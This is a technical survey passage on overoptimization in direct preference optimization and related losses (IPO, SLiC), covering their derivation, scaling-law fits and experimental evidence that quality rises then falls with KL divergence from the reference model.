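# Overoptimization in Direct Preference Optimization and Other Direct Alignment Algorithms

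## How preference training works without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward responses like the better ones. DPO is one of the direct alignment algorithms, which learn from such comparisons without first fitting a separate model to score responses. Overoptimization occurs when, past some point in training, the model's responses get worse even though the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, keeps improving. The term comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does fit a separate scoring model. The DPO loss is a rearrangement of the RLHF objective, so this section begins with RLHF.

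### Demonstrations, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call the model a policy and write this probability as π(y|x). After pretraining the model on general text, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. They then usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, π_ref, and measure later changes against it.

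Supervised fine-tuning can only imitate the answers in its dataset. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note that reference summaries often come from web documents and may not have the best quality or the preferred style. Comparisons can avoid this limit because a rater can recognize the better of two summaries without being able to write it. Zhao and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset, built from Reddit posts, which has 117,000 training posts with human summaries and, separately, 64,000 human judgements comparing summaries written by several models. Each judgement gives a preference pair: a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

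To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how a judgement arises. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a numerical reward r(x,y) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference alone:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. This is a strong assumption because if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that preferences fit the model only when, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Circular preferences violate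 this condition, but preferences with a consistent ranking can violate it too, and a larger network does not remove the misfit.

### Expected reward minus a penalty for drift

RLHF proceeds in two stages after supervised fine-tuning. Developers first train a reward model on the pairs by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). They then adjust the policy to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy itself. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model:

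KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y sampled from π.

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. At 3 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. This is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses, whereas the forward KL averages over the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1.

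The standard algorithm for the second stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy. This is called online training because the responses come from the current policy as it changes. Offline training instead uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Zhao and colleagues note that the online loop requires extra reward and value networks, which can each be as large as the policy, and slow sampling at every step.

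### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model and the sampling loop together. The derivation takes four steps.

The first step finds the best possible policy for a given reward. For one prompt, define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, π_opt takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. Substituting these definitions into the RLHF objective turns it into

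β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π_opt is the unique maximizer. The formula is impractical to use directly because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write.

The second step solves the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

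Third, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes the intractable sum Z(x).

The last step replaces π_opt with the policy under training, π, and inserts the reward difference into the likelihood of the observed preferences. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

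The DPO loss uses only probabilities that the policy or the reference model can compute directly. The implicit reward of a response is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The margin m is the log-ratio of the preferred response y⁺ minus that of the rejected response y⁻, without the factor β, so the loss is −log σ(βm). Its gradient pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, both with weight β · σ(−βm). The push is therefore strong for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and almost zero for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

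*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) restates the result that the DPO and RLHF objectives have the same global optimum if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward is the optimal one. This equivalence describes the end point under ideal data, whereas a real run has a finite set of pairs that cover a tiny part of the space of possible responses. The derivation also does not describe the path that training takes on those pairs.

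### One general loss, three shapes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) expresses DPO and two related methods as a single loss, g(βm), averaged over the pairs. The methods differ in the function g. DPO uses the negative log-sigmoid. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses the squared distance from a fixed target. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, which falls in a straight line and then stays at zero.

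Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected response 0.04, and that after some training the policy gives them 0.03 and 0.02. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, so software adds up the logarithms token by token.) The log-ratio of the preferred response is log(0.03/0.02) = 0.405, and that of the rejected response is log(0.02/0.04) = −0.693. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.041 and −0.069. The margin m is 1.099, so βm is 0.110. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the recorded preference now has probability σ(0.110) = 0.527, up from 0.5 before training.

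| Method | g(z), with z = βm | Loss before training (z = 0) | Loss on this pair (z = 0.110) | Where g is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | 0.693 | 0.640 | nowhere; it falls forever |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1.000 | 0.792 | at z = 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1.000 | 0.890 | at z = 1 and beyond |

At β = 0.1, z = 1 means a margin of 10, so the policy must multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. The loss functions differ in how strongly they push the margin after that point, which affects how far the policy drifts from the reference model.

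The general form tidies up two methods that looked somewhat different when their inventors published them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write IPO with a coefficient τ and regress the margin on 1/τ when the first response of a pair wins and on 0 when it loses. If each pair counts in both orders, the best single margin is 1/(2τ), so β in the general form corresponds to 2τ. The departure is larger for SLiC. The loss of Zhao and colleagues is

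max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x).

The hinge loss in the original SLiC recipe compares raw log-probabilities against a chosen gap δ, without using a reference model. An added term with weight λ, an ordinary supervised loss on a target response, keeps the policy from drifting. This term does the job of the KL penalty without a second copy of the model in memory. Rafailov and colleagues' results for "SLiC" are for the general form of the hinge, which includes the reference model, so they may not carry over to the original recipe.

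### Overoptimization when a reward model exists

The standard measurement for explicit reward models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. It followed d(a − b d) when they instead sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Larger proxies and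 more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### What the term can mean when the reward is the policy

In that experiment the reward model and the policy are separate, so one can plot the reward model's score as the policy changes. DPO combines the two in a single model. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimization would appear in DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model, is "not well-defined" for direct alignment algorithms.

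The old definition of overoptimization does not transfer to the implicit reward. By the definition of KL divergence, the implicit reward averaged over the policy's own responses equals β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), so a rise in this average means only that the policy has drifted further from the reference model. Subtracting the penalty β · KL, as the RLHF objective does, leaves exactly zero. Zero is also the highest value that any policy could reach under this implicit reward, because the normalizing sum Z(x) is then the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is one. The policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward throughout training, and it makes no sense to ask whether training has pushed it too far against that reward.

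Training lowers the preference loss on the recorded pairs by widening the implicit-reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. Overoptimization can therefore be defined as a fall in true quality while this loss keeps improving. True quality means whatever the preference labels are meant to represent. Researchers estimate it with human judges, a held-out gold reward model, or a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a comparison response. Rafailov and colleagues measured the win rate with GPT-4 as the judge and the dataset's own summaries as the comparison, and found that it rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

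Two policies can have the same loss on the worked pair but differ in the quality of their responses. For example, a different policy could give the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.0067. Both are less likely than under the reference model, but the margin is again 1.099 and all three losses are the same as before. The reference model placed 94% of its probability on other responses, while this policy places more than 98% there. The loss on the pair does not depend on whether those other responses are good.

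### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new examples of the same kind. The standard way to detect this is to hold out some preference pairs and check whether the loss on them starts to rise. This check can miss overoptimization, because the held-out pairs contain the same kind of responses as the training pairs, while quality depends on what the policy now writes, which may not resemble the responses in either set.

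*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes overoptimization as a causal or counterfactual phenomenon, because an offline dataset records how raters judged certain responses but not how they would have judged others. In support, the paper cites the finding that online methods, which collect feedback on new responses, reduce overoptimization. This finding fits the explanation well but is not enough on its own to establish it, because online training changes other things too.

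Theoretical work on DPO as a prediction problem supports the same conclusion. Wills and colleagues treat the loss as logistic regression on pairs and define accuracy as how often the policy raises the odds of the response that raters prefer, relative to the reference model. They show that this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is the gap between the expected loss on new pairs and its minimum. Lowering the expected loss toward its minimum therefore guarantees correct reweighting within pairs. Wills and colleagues state explicitly that this does not establish that the policy generates better responses, since both responses in a pair can lose probability.

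Experiments support this. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between win rate and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures; it disappeared among models of the same size. Some of their runs also peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before any example had been repeated. Zhao and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem a year earlier. When they trained directly on human feedback about other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer without leveling off.

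Ordinary overfitting still happens in this training and can make drift worse. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that raters would prefer 80% of the time. If the dataset holds only a few judgements, all of them may favour that response by chance, making the observed preference 100%. The policy that best fits those data under DPO gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy as intended.

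## Experiments in which quality rises and then falls

The main evidence for overoptimization in direct alignment comes from a large set of training runs by Rafailov and colleagues. They varied the loss, the model size and the coefficient β. For each run, they measured how far the policy had drifted from the reference model and how often a judge preferred its responses.

### Training runs on Reddit summaries

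Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at sizes of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on 92,000 preference pairs from the same dataset. Each prompt contained a post with its title and forum. Every run lasted one epoch, or one pass over the data. They tested three losses, three model sizes and seven values of β, for a total of 63 configurations.

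To measure quality, they sampled a summary from the policy for each of 256 prompts held out from training. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset. They randomized the order of the two summaries because judge models can favor a response for its position. They also used the same prompts to estimate the reverse KL divergence.

A win rate near 50% based on 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two runs that differ by 3 or 4 points may be equally good. Using the same prompts for every run helps a little, since an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all the win rates together. Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once and give no error bars, explaining that they used their limited compute to cover more configurations. A dip in one curve is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization, and the case for it depends on the same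 shape appearing across losses and model sizes.

### The shape of the results

Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the reference model in two ways. One set of plots shows only the end of each run, so the points differ in β, and runs with a smaller β generally end farther from the reference model. The other set adds four evenly spaced checkpoints from within each run. In both sets, the win rate for all three losses rises with KL divergence up to a point and then falls.

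Plotting all the checkpoints on a single curve assumes that those with the same KL divergence have the same quality, even if one comes from the start of a run with a small β and another from the end of a run with a large β. This assumption agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but Rafailov and colleagues do not report a separate test of it for direct alignment.

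The plots over time show when the decline begins. With a wide KL budget, meaning a small β that lets the policy drift far, the 6.9B models did best after about 25% of the epoch. Their win rate then fell while the KL divergence went on rising. The smaller models followed a similar course. (The caption for the smaller models links the decline to a "low KL budget", which contradicts the main text and is probably a slip for a weak KL constraint.)

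A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size of 128. The learning rate increased gradually over the first 150 updates, so measured quality in these runs peaked soon after the learning rate reached its full value. Since the checkpoints are far apart, the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later. A different learning rate would probably also move the peak, so the 25% figure is best read as specific to this training setup rather than as a general rule for when to stop.

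DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO declined less, and at the same β its runs generally ended at a lower KL divergence. The 6.9B model trained with IPO was the main exception in the study, showing little or no overoptimization. IPO may have declined less because its policies stopped moving away from the reference model near the point where quality peaks. If so, IPO would be safer than DPO at a given β but no better at a given KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues do not separate this explanation from the possibility that IPO performs better at the same KL divergence.

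At the same β, the 1B model drifted much farther than the larger ones, reached lower win rates and began to degrade almost immediately. The 6.9B model was the least prone to decline.

The benefit of size that Rafailov and colleagues observed could come from a better implicit reward. In direct alignment, one network serves as both the policy and the implicit reward, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model. Their experiment could not vary the two separately, but this explanation would be consistent with earlier work on reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but it overoptimized no more or less than the smaller one. The size of the reward model did matter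 in those experiments.

In a smaller check, they trained Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contains comparisons between replies from an AI assistant. As they varied β, the win rate again rose and then fell with increasing KL divergence, so the pattern is probably not specific to Pythia or to summarization. However, the check covered only DPO and SLiC and left out the loss that had shown the mildest decline. In another variation, on the 2.8B Pythia model, a penalty on response length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

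### A formula for the rise and fall

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here R is the quality measure, and a and b are again fitted constants. The square root makes d behave more like an ordinary distance, because doubling a small change in the policy multiplies the KL divergence by about four but only roughly doubles its square root.

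When a and b are both positive, one can find the peak by setting the slope to zero:

R′(d) = a − b − b log d = 0

log d\* = a/b − 1

d\* = exp(a/b − 1).

The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative, so this point is a maximum. Substituting d\* into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R(d\*) = d\*(a − b(a/b − 1)) = b · d\*.

The curve returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times d\*. Since KL divergence is the square of d, the KL divergence at that point is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

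To illustrate, let R be the gain in win rate over the reference model, and take the invented values a = 0.12 and b = 0.05. Then a/b = 2.4 and d\* = exp(1.4), or about 4.1. The win rate peaks at a KL divergence of about 16 nats, where it is 20 percentage points above its starting value. It falls back to that value at d = 11.0, a KL divergence of about 121 nats.

The formula can also be written in terms of u = d/d\*, the drift as a fraction of the drift at the peak:

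R(d) = b · d\* · u(1 − log u).

This version shows that every curve in the family has the same shape. The constants a and b determine the peak's position and height, but they do not change how steep the decline is relative to the rise. A fit to the rising part of the curve therefore predicts all of the falling part, and a later experiment could test that prediction.

The curve is also very flat near its peak. The policy has 95% of the maximum gain at half the peak's KL divergence, and 92% at twice the peak's KL divergence. In the invented example, these shortfalls are 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points of win rate, both smaller than the standard error of a measurement on 256 prompts. An experiment of this size can show that a heavily trained policy has become worse, but it cannot locate the best stopping point precisely.

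Errors in the fitted constants make this problem worse, because d\* depends exponentially on their ratio. If a stays at 0.12, raising b by 10% to 0.055 moves the peak from 16 nats to about 11, and lowering it by 10% to 0.045 moves the peak to 28 nats. In a real fit the errors in a and b tend to partly offset each other, so the peak may be less uncertain than in this example. Even so, a KL target calculated from such a fit needs an error range.

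### How well the data support the formula

The formula with the logarithm has about half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL divergence. This is good evidence against the quadratic in KL, which is symmetric around its peak and so cannot rise fast and then decline slowly. But Rafailov and colleagues also report that a quadratic in d fits about as well as the formula with the logarithm.

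The table below compares the three shapes, using the invented example. All three curves start at zero and have the same peak.

| Gain in win rate at a KL divergence of | 1 | 4 | 16.4 (peak) | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(a − b log d) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic in d | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic in KL | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −1.49 (impossible) |

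Up to 36 nats, the first two rows differ by at most about 0.03, which is roughly the standard error of one measured win rate. They differ clearly only at 64 nats, about four times the KL divergence at the peak. The comparison of errors therefore supports using the square root of KL divergence but provides little support for the logarithm in particular.

The quadratic in d is the curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. The win rates from direct alignment fit this curve and the one for reinforcement learning about equally well, so they do not show which of the two older methods DPO resembles as it degrades.

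A second difficulty is that the formula gives R = 0 when there is no drift, but a fine-tuned model that has not yet seen any preference pairs will still win some comparisons against the summaries in the dataset. Starting at zero was correct for Gao and colleagues, who shifted the scores of every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula without a constant for the starting win rate and do not state whether they subtracted it before fitting.

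The choice of R greatly changes the point at which the curve predicts that training has undone all of its benefit, even if the peak stays in the same place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference model wins 30% of comparisons and the best policy, at 16 nats, wins 50%. If R is the gain over the reference model, the win rate returns to 30% at about 121 nats. If R is the win rate itself, it returns to 30% at about 67 nats. The second curve also predicts that the policy is worse than the reference model until it has drifted by about 1 nat, which is an artifact of forcing the curve through zero.

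Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even in its original use, the formula probably does not hold near zero, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but this version was substantially worse at predicting scores at higher KL divergence. They also tried a power law with a third constant, and the best fits were close to the logarithm. They chose the formula because it worked on their data and did not derive it from a theory of how policies degrade.

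Win rates are also bounded, unlike reward model scores. The formula falls without limit as d increases, but a win rate cannot go below zero. Near the upper limit, a large improvement in quality changes the win rate only slightly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, raising a response's reward advantage from 2 to 3 increases its chance of winning only from 88% to 95%. A curve that fits underlying quality exactly would therefore fit the win rate only approximately. These limits do not explain the hump itself, because a policy whose quality kept improving in the judge's view would not lose more comparisons.

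The finding that quality rises and then falls would not hold if the judge's preferences differed systematically from people's. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo supplied every win rate, while humans supplied the preference labels used in training. A fall in win rate is evidence of a fall in true quality only to the extent that the judge agrees with human raters, including on the unusual responses that heavily trained policies produce. Human ratings at a few points along the curve would have tested this agreement directly.

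The most important gap is that Rafailov and colleagues did not test their formula on new data. They report how closely it fits the win rates they had already collected, but give no predictions for held-out KL values or for a fourth model size. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves at low KL divergence and checked the predictions at higher values. For best-of-n sampling, they chose the formula after seeing only samples of up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and then tested it with up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they also found that a could stay constant across reward models of different sizes while b changed smoothly, which makes it possible to predict the curve for a new size. Rafailov and colleagues show that the hump recurs and give a convenient formula for describing it, but the term "scaling law" usually implies more than that.

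Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also question whether the formula is the best choice for explicit reward models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they propose a different law, based on an analogy with using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution. They labeled the data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fits better than the alternatives they tried. Their experiments optimize against a separate reward model, so they don't show whether the new law also describes DPO.

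### Larger models and repeated epochs

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on larger models in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained versions of Zephyr and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Yi with 34 billion. The data came from UltraFeedback, in which various language models wrote four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 scored them. Each preference pair contains the highest-scoring response and one of the other three.

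After every epoch, Llama-3-70B-Instruct acted as the judge and compared responses to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Barla and colleagues measured the win rate against the model as it was before preference training. This avoids the problem of the unknown starting value, because a model compared with itself has an expected win rate of 50%. A result below 50% would mean that preference training had made the model worse.

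On all the models, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. The same pattern therefore appears in a model about five times as large as the biggest Pythia model, with a different dataset and judge. This also makes it less likely that the original result depended on some peculiarity of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of summaries.

The new curves, however, have epochs rather than KL divergence on the horizontal axis, so they cannot be used to test the formula. They also cover repeated passes over the same pairs. After the first epoch, a policy can memorize individual examples, and ordinary overfitting may account for part of the decline. The earlier Pythia runs lasted only one epoch, which rules out this explanation, but the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. Testing whether a 34-billion-parameter model also declines within the first epoch would require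 another experiment.

The Pythia runs with small β peaked within the first epoch, while these runs improved for several. The training methods differ too much to identify the cause. Rafailov and colleagues started from their own fine-tuned models and varied β widely. Barla and colleagues kept β at 0.1 and used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's size. Their learning rate was twenty times as high, although low-rank adaptation commonly uses higher rates. Like the 25% figure, the number of epochs before the peak is therefore not universal.

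The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. All runs used a single random seed, and the error bands in the plots show only the variation between prompts. The experiment was also designed to compare DPO with a new method, PEPO, which combines several cautiously trained models. DPO might have declined later or less if its β and learning rate had been tuned for each model. These choices seem less likely to explain why quality rose and then fell on every model, which suggests that DPO is prone to this pattern.

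### Other experiments since 2025

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeats the original study most closely. The researchers again used the TL;DR summaries, trained for two epochs, and used a gold reward model as the judge. They plotted win rate against √KL and fitted the curve of Gao and colleagues to the results. They tested a variant of DPO that reweights the training examples to correct for the difference between the responses in the dataset and those the current policy would write. With weak regularization, this variant showed no overoptimization and stayed at a much lower KL divergence than the other methods.

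The researchers tried several limits on how large the variant's example weights could become. The setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL divergence. Within that range, more drift accompanied better responses, which complicates the view that drift itself lowers quality. Gao and colleagues had warned against comparing different methods by KL divergence alone. A policy can change in ways unrelated to quality, which adds KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior considerably. The KL divergence at which DPO's quality peaks is therefore not a limit for other training methods.

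*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with several variants on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Its main result is that the best performance of a method that adjusts the KL penalty during training exceeds DPO's best. Four settings per method are enough for this comparison but give little information about the exact shape of a curve. The paper also describes humped curves as common among direct alignment algorithms, but it apparently bases this on the 2024 experiments, so the statement is not independent confirmation.

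*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) studies models that complete tasks by calling software tools. The researchers trained with 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps, and evaluated the results on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark where success depends on completing the task rather than on how much a judge likes the wording. They describe three settings in detail. One improved performance on airline, retail and banking tasks, another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and the third made the model lose earlier abilities on airline and retail tasks.

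These results show that badly chosen DPO settings can destroy abilities that a benchmark measures objectively. They do not show quality rising and then falling, because the settings differ in several respects and the researchers did not plot success against KL divergence. A learning rate that was too high could have caused the same collapse without any earlier peak in quality.

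## How far each loss pushes the model, and what β controls

In the Pythia runs, a smaller β generally left the policy farther from the reference model. The DPO loss contains no KL penalty, although this result fits the common description of β as the strength of one. The loss only multiplies the margin of each recorded pair by β, so the policy's drift depends on how wide a margin the loss favors and how quickly training widens it.

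### Why DPO's best margin is infinite

Suppose several raters compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefers y⁺. The average DPO loss on this pair is

−p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm),

which is lowest when σ(βm) = p, or

m = (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)].

If p is 0.8, the best margin is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5. As long as the raters disagree, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended. But preference datasets often have a single judgement per pair, so the observed p is 1 for the response that won. The logarithm and the best margin are then infinite for any β.

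Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who gave the example of a few unanimous judgements, trace this failure to a function that DPO and RLHF share. Their general objective, ΨPO, maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL divergence, where p is now the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one from the distribution that produced the data. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both correspond to Ψ(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], which has no upper limit. Raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.996 increases this Ψ about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73.

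RLHF has the same flaw in principle, but developers regularize the reward model, and it usually underfits labels of 0 and 1, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation and adds that DPO's policies may become deterministic.

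The argument concerns the minimum of the loss, and a real run may stop far short of it. A language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the margins finite even if each pair has only one label. Large margins also grow slowly. Under plain gradient descent, if the model's sensitivity to each update stays constant, they grow roughly as log(t)/β, where t is the training time, so doubling the length of the run adds only about 7 to the margin at β = 0.1. Some Pythia runs began to decline after a quarter of an epoch, so the infinite optimum cannot be the whole explanation, and how strongly the loss pushes the model during training also matters.

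### Where IPO and SLiC stop

IPO replaces Ψ with the identity function, which cannot exceed 1 because p is a probability. For the best policy under this objective, the margin between two responses is

m = (1/τ)[P(y⁺ beats μ) − P(y⁻ beats μ)],

where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. The difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so the margin is at most 1/τ. Suppose μ produces only two responses, equally often, and every rater prefers the first. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the best margin is 1/(2τ). Unanimous labels thus lead to a finite margin that depends on the coefficient.

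In the general form that Rafailov and colleagues use, IPO's target margin is 1/β, and SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches that value. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the margin at β = 0.1. Its values are gradients divided by β, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means the loss widens the margin.

| Margin | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
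| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| IPO | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss always pushes a pair's margin up, but more weakly as the margin grows. IPO's loss pushes the margin back down if it exceeds 10. SLiC's loss has no gradient on such a pair, so updates on other pairs can increase its margin further.

A margin of 10 requires only small changes in token probabilities. If both responses have 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the preferred response by 5% and lower that of each token in the rejected response by 5%.

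IPO's finite target may explain why its Pythia runs drifted and declined less. But SLiC also has a finite stopping point, and it performed much like DPO. Either IPO's pull back toward its target matters, or few pairs reached a margin where the losses differ in this way. Measuring the margins during those runs could have distinguished the two explanations.

Other experiments give IPO mixed support. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which compares training methods on a puzzle task, DPO needed a larger β to stay stable, while IPO's accuracy depended less on β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then tested them on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. Both DPO and IPO lowered the scores significantly, while a method with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model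 preserved them. IPO's limit on the margin between responses in the training data does not necessarily preserve abilities that the data doesn't cover.

IPO's constants also vary between papers, so a value of β copied from one may have a different effect in another. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as (βm − 1/2)², which puts the target at 5 instead of 10 when β = 0.1. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives it as (m − 1/(2β))², which has the same target as the survey's version but a gradient 100 times as large at β = 0.1. Lowering β makes the first updates larger with this version but smaller with the survey's. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the KL term has the weight 1/β, so a larger β means weaker regularization.

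### β also changes the size of the updates

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin m is −βσ(−βm). The β inside the sigmoid determines how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and the β in front scales every update. Lowering β therefore lets the margin grow further before the gradient fades, but also slows training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the slower training can outweigh the room for a larger margin, so that a very small β leaves the policy close to the reference model.

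Kruzhilov explains this with a simple threshold model. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the gradient falls below a tolerance t, which stands for noise, a falling learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting βσ(−βm) equal to t gives the margin at which training stops:

m_stop = (1/β) log(β/t − 1), for β > 2t.

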